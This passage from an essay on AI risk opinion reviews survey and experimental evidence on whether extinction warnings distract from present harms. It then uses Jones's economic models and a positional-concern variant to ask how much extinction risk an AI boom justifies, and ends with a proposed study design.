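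A person who feels this way might dismiss a warning from the head of an AI company as advertising, but she might also conclude that someone should restrain him. The same survey identified a group of fairly affluent, progressive people who tended to distrust AI developers. Sixty percent of that group, a higher share than in any other, thought there was too little regulation of AI. However, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found no reliable link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI among 14,239 people in seven countries.

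Neither survey varied who gave the warning. Republicans liked the plan for public ownership of AI stock less when it carried Bernie Sanders's name, so a billionaire's name might also make a warning about extinction less persuasive, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

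Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

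The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no result for that measure. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically reliable after they corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
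| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |

Only one of the last three rows contains a negative number, though all three would if the headlines had distracted people. The fall of 0.42 points in the second study narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about existential risks.

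This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about present harms, but it can't show what years of such headlines would do. Participants also didn't have to divide anything scarce between the two problems. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a regulator has limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence that individuals aren't distracted from present harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

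Müller and Spielkamp note that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. This alone doesn't show that work on present harms lost funding, because without the fear of extinction, the foundation might have spent the money on malaria or pandemics.

Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and so diverts attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why investment and fear grew together: ChatGPT attracted investors, and the faster development that followed made more people worry. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from current harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

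Some laws could reduce both current harms from AI and catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and liability rules that could later help with catastrophic risks. They warn that politicians might settle for smaller measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

In *Inequality and the Long Term Future*, Schmidt and Juijn argue that greater inequality could increase existential risk, which would give longtermists a reason to reduce inequality. They call this part of their argument somewhat speculative. Müller and Spielkamp suggest one way this could happen, with human rights violations weakening democracy and leaving countries less able to cooperate against a common threat.

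### How much risk the boom is worth

Concern about rank can make people more cautious about AI because it reduces what they gain from it. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), offers a way to estimate how much risk a gain justifies. American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption. Jones therefore gives a year of life a value of 6 and death a value of 0.

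In the simplest version of Jones's model, the value of life rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds 0.69. If AI made consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carried a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, it would be best to use it for 40 years. People would then have a two-in-three chance of becoming 55 times as rich and a one-in-three chance of being dead. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, it would be best to stop immediately. Jones made up both risks to illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

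The following calculation is also an illustration, not an estimate. It replaces the 40 years with a single gamble, treats income as consumption, and adds a concern for other people's income, which Jones's model doesn't include. After the boom, the value of a person's life is

*V* = 6 + ln(rise in own income) − *g* × ln(rise in average income).

Here *g* again measures positional concern, but it applies to the logarithm of average income instead of to dollars. The person should accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 6/*V*, because at that risk the gamble is worth as much as her present life.

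If your income doubles and you don't care about anyone else's, *V* is 6.69 and a risk of up to about 10 percent is worth taking. If average income also rises tenfold and your *g* is 0.25, *V* is 6.12 and the limit falls to about 2 percent. If your *g* is above about 0.3, the same boom makes you worse off even if it is safe, so no risk is worth taking.

The surveys suggest that many people's *g* could be near these values. In this version of the model, *g* is above 0.26 for the third of Germans who chose the higher-ranking world, and above one third for the half of Solnick and Hemenway's Harvard respondents who did so. But some of them may have chosen that world because it had the smaller gap, and people may compare themselves less with distant AI owners than with the "others" in a survey question.

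The amount of acceptable risk also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In another version of Jones's model, it loses value faster. A person who faces the same single gamble and doesn't care about rank would then accept a risk of up to about 8 percent to double their income, and no more than one in seven even for infinite income.

Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than faster economic growth does. In this second version, which accounts more fully for growth over time, Jones finds that AI-driven growth of 10 percent a year justifies a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also doubled life expectancy to 200 years, the limit would be 29 percent. People mostly care less about how their health compares with others' than about how their income does, so someone who wouldn't risk her life for unequal economic growth might still risk it for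 a cure.

### Why dislike of the gap doesn't make extinction acceptable

The same illustration can test whether people have less reason to prevent extinction if a few owners would dominate the future. Suppose AI is coming whatever anyone does, and the only choice is whether to make it safer. For the person with a *g* of 0.25, extinction would destroy a life worth 6.12, compared with 6.69 if she didn't mind being behind. Her dislike therefore lowers the value of preventing extinction by only about 9 percent, although it lowers the risk she would accept for the boom by about 80 percent.

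The effects differ so much because the boom adds little to a life already worth 6, and falling behind cancels most of that gain, whereas extinction would remove the life's entire value. For the unequal future to be no better than death, her *g* would have to be about 2.9, far higher than anyone's needs to be to explain the answers in these surveys.

Longtermists could apply the same reasoning to future generations. Even if inequality made each future life slightly less valuable, there would still be an enormous number of lives worth protecting. The argument would fail if the owners treated everyone else so badly that life was hardly worth living. But someone who fears that outcome has a second AI disaster to prevent, and might want to slow AI for both reasons.

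However, people don't necessarily respond to an appeal in this way. A description of trillions of happy lives may not move someone who pictures other people's descendants living in galaxies that other people own. She may also deny that people who never exist lose anything. She could still vote to slow AI, because she would be giving up only an economic boom she doesn't much want in exchange for a better chance of staying alive.

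Someone concerned about inequality doesn't need to accept longtermism to support spending on AI safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that valuing a life at $10 million justifies paying $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. In most of the scenarios he considers, a country could justify spending at least 1 percent of its yearly output on reducing AI risk, even if it placed no value on future generations.

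Longtermists might even accept a larger risk than she would. In Jones's 2023 model, giving the future more weight reduces the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI doubled life expectancy for every later generation, a utilitarian who counted all those lives equally would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction. Jones notes that waiting until researchers can make AI safer may be better, and a longtermist willing to wait could keep most of the benefit at a smaller risk.

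The public's preferences are at least consistent with caution based on ordinary concerns. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first. The questions weren't about extinction, and people may have been thinking of surveillance or accidents.

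People with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others. Jones's model predicts the opposite, because an extra dollar benefits poor people more, which should make them more willing to gamble. But that prediction assumes everyone's income grows at the same rate. If a person with the same starting income and the same *g* of 0.25 expected to become a hundred times richer while the average rose tenfold, she would accept a risk of about 40 percent. Professionals may be less cautious because they expect a larger share of the gains, or because they think AI is less dangerous.

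### The pressure to join the race

So far the person has been deciding whether the boom should happen at all. If other people will go ahead anyway, fear of being left behind gives her a reason to join them. Suppose average income rises tenfold whatever she does. If she works for an AI company, her own income doubles, but her work adds to the risk that AI kills her. If she doesn't, her income stays the same.

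| Strength of positional concern (*g*) | Highest risk she would accept if she could decide for everyone | Highest extra risk she would accept to join a boom that will happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 11.3% |
| 0.35 | None | 11.8% |

With a *g* of 0.35, she would vote against even a safe boom. But once the boom is certain, she would accept a larger risk to join it than someone who didn't care about rank. Staying out no longer protects her position, and the life she would be risking is worth less to her because she has already fallen behind.

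Someone who worries about falling behind others could campaign to slow AI and also apply for a job at an AI company without contradicting herself. If everyone reasons this way, they may all take a risk that they would have voted against. An enforceable agreement to slow down would change her choice, because she could keep her position without joining the race to build AI.

As the critic of *AI 2040* warned, fear of a permanent underclass increases the pressure to race. A credible promise to share the gains afterwards would reduce that pressure, but it might also make people more willing to accept a risky boom. If half of the gains were guaranteed to people like Ben, voters would have more to gain from taking the risk.

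### Testing both attitudes in the same people

No published study seems to report how people's concern about inequality relates to their acceptance of longtermist arguments. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues comes closest, because the same people judged messages about inequality and existential risk. But the published results don't show whether people who liked one also liked the other. Any link would also be hard to interpret, because the messages competed with one another, so anyone who favoured a message about inequality had fewer chances to favour one about extinction.

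A better study would measure the two attitudes separately. In a first session, participants could divide real money with strangers, as in the Danish experiment, to show how much they dislike having more than others and having less. They could also answer questions about whether wealth is fair and whether the rich have too much power. A few weeks later, when the first session would be less likely to influence their answers, they would read a longtermist argument for reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

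The researchers would vary two details of the argument at random. Half of the participants would read that everyone shares the wealth of the long future, and the other half that a few families own almost all of it. Everyone would be comfortable in both cases. The argument would come from either a technology billionaire or a university scientist. A control group would read about something unrelated.

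Participants would then say whether they supported spending public money to prevent extinction. They would divide a fixed budget between preventing extinction, reducing the harms that AI causes now and addressing other problems, which would test for distraction in a way that separate ratings can't. Finally, they would give the largest risk of extinction they would accept for an AI boom that doubled their income, and say whether they would take a well-paid job at an AI company if the boom were certain.

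If people who dislike inequality became less supportive only when a few families owned the future, inequality would be making them value that future less. If they became less supportive only when the billionaire made the argument, distrust would be a better explanation. They might also rate the longtermist argument poorly in every version but accept less risk than other people, which would fit the idea that concern about inequality favours caution.

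With 1,000 people in each of the five groups, the researchers could split participants into those with above-average and below-average concern about inequality. They could compare how much concentrated ownership changed support in each half, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Detecting a smaller difference would require a larger sample.
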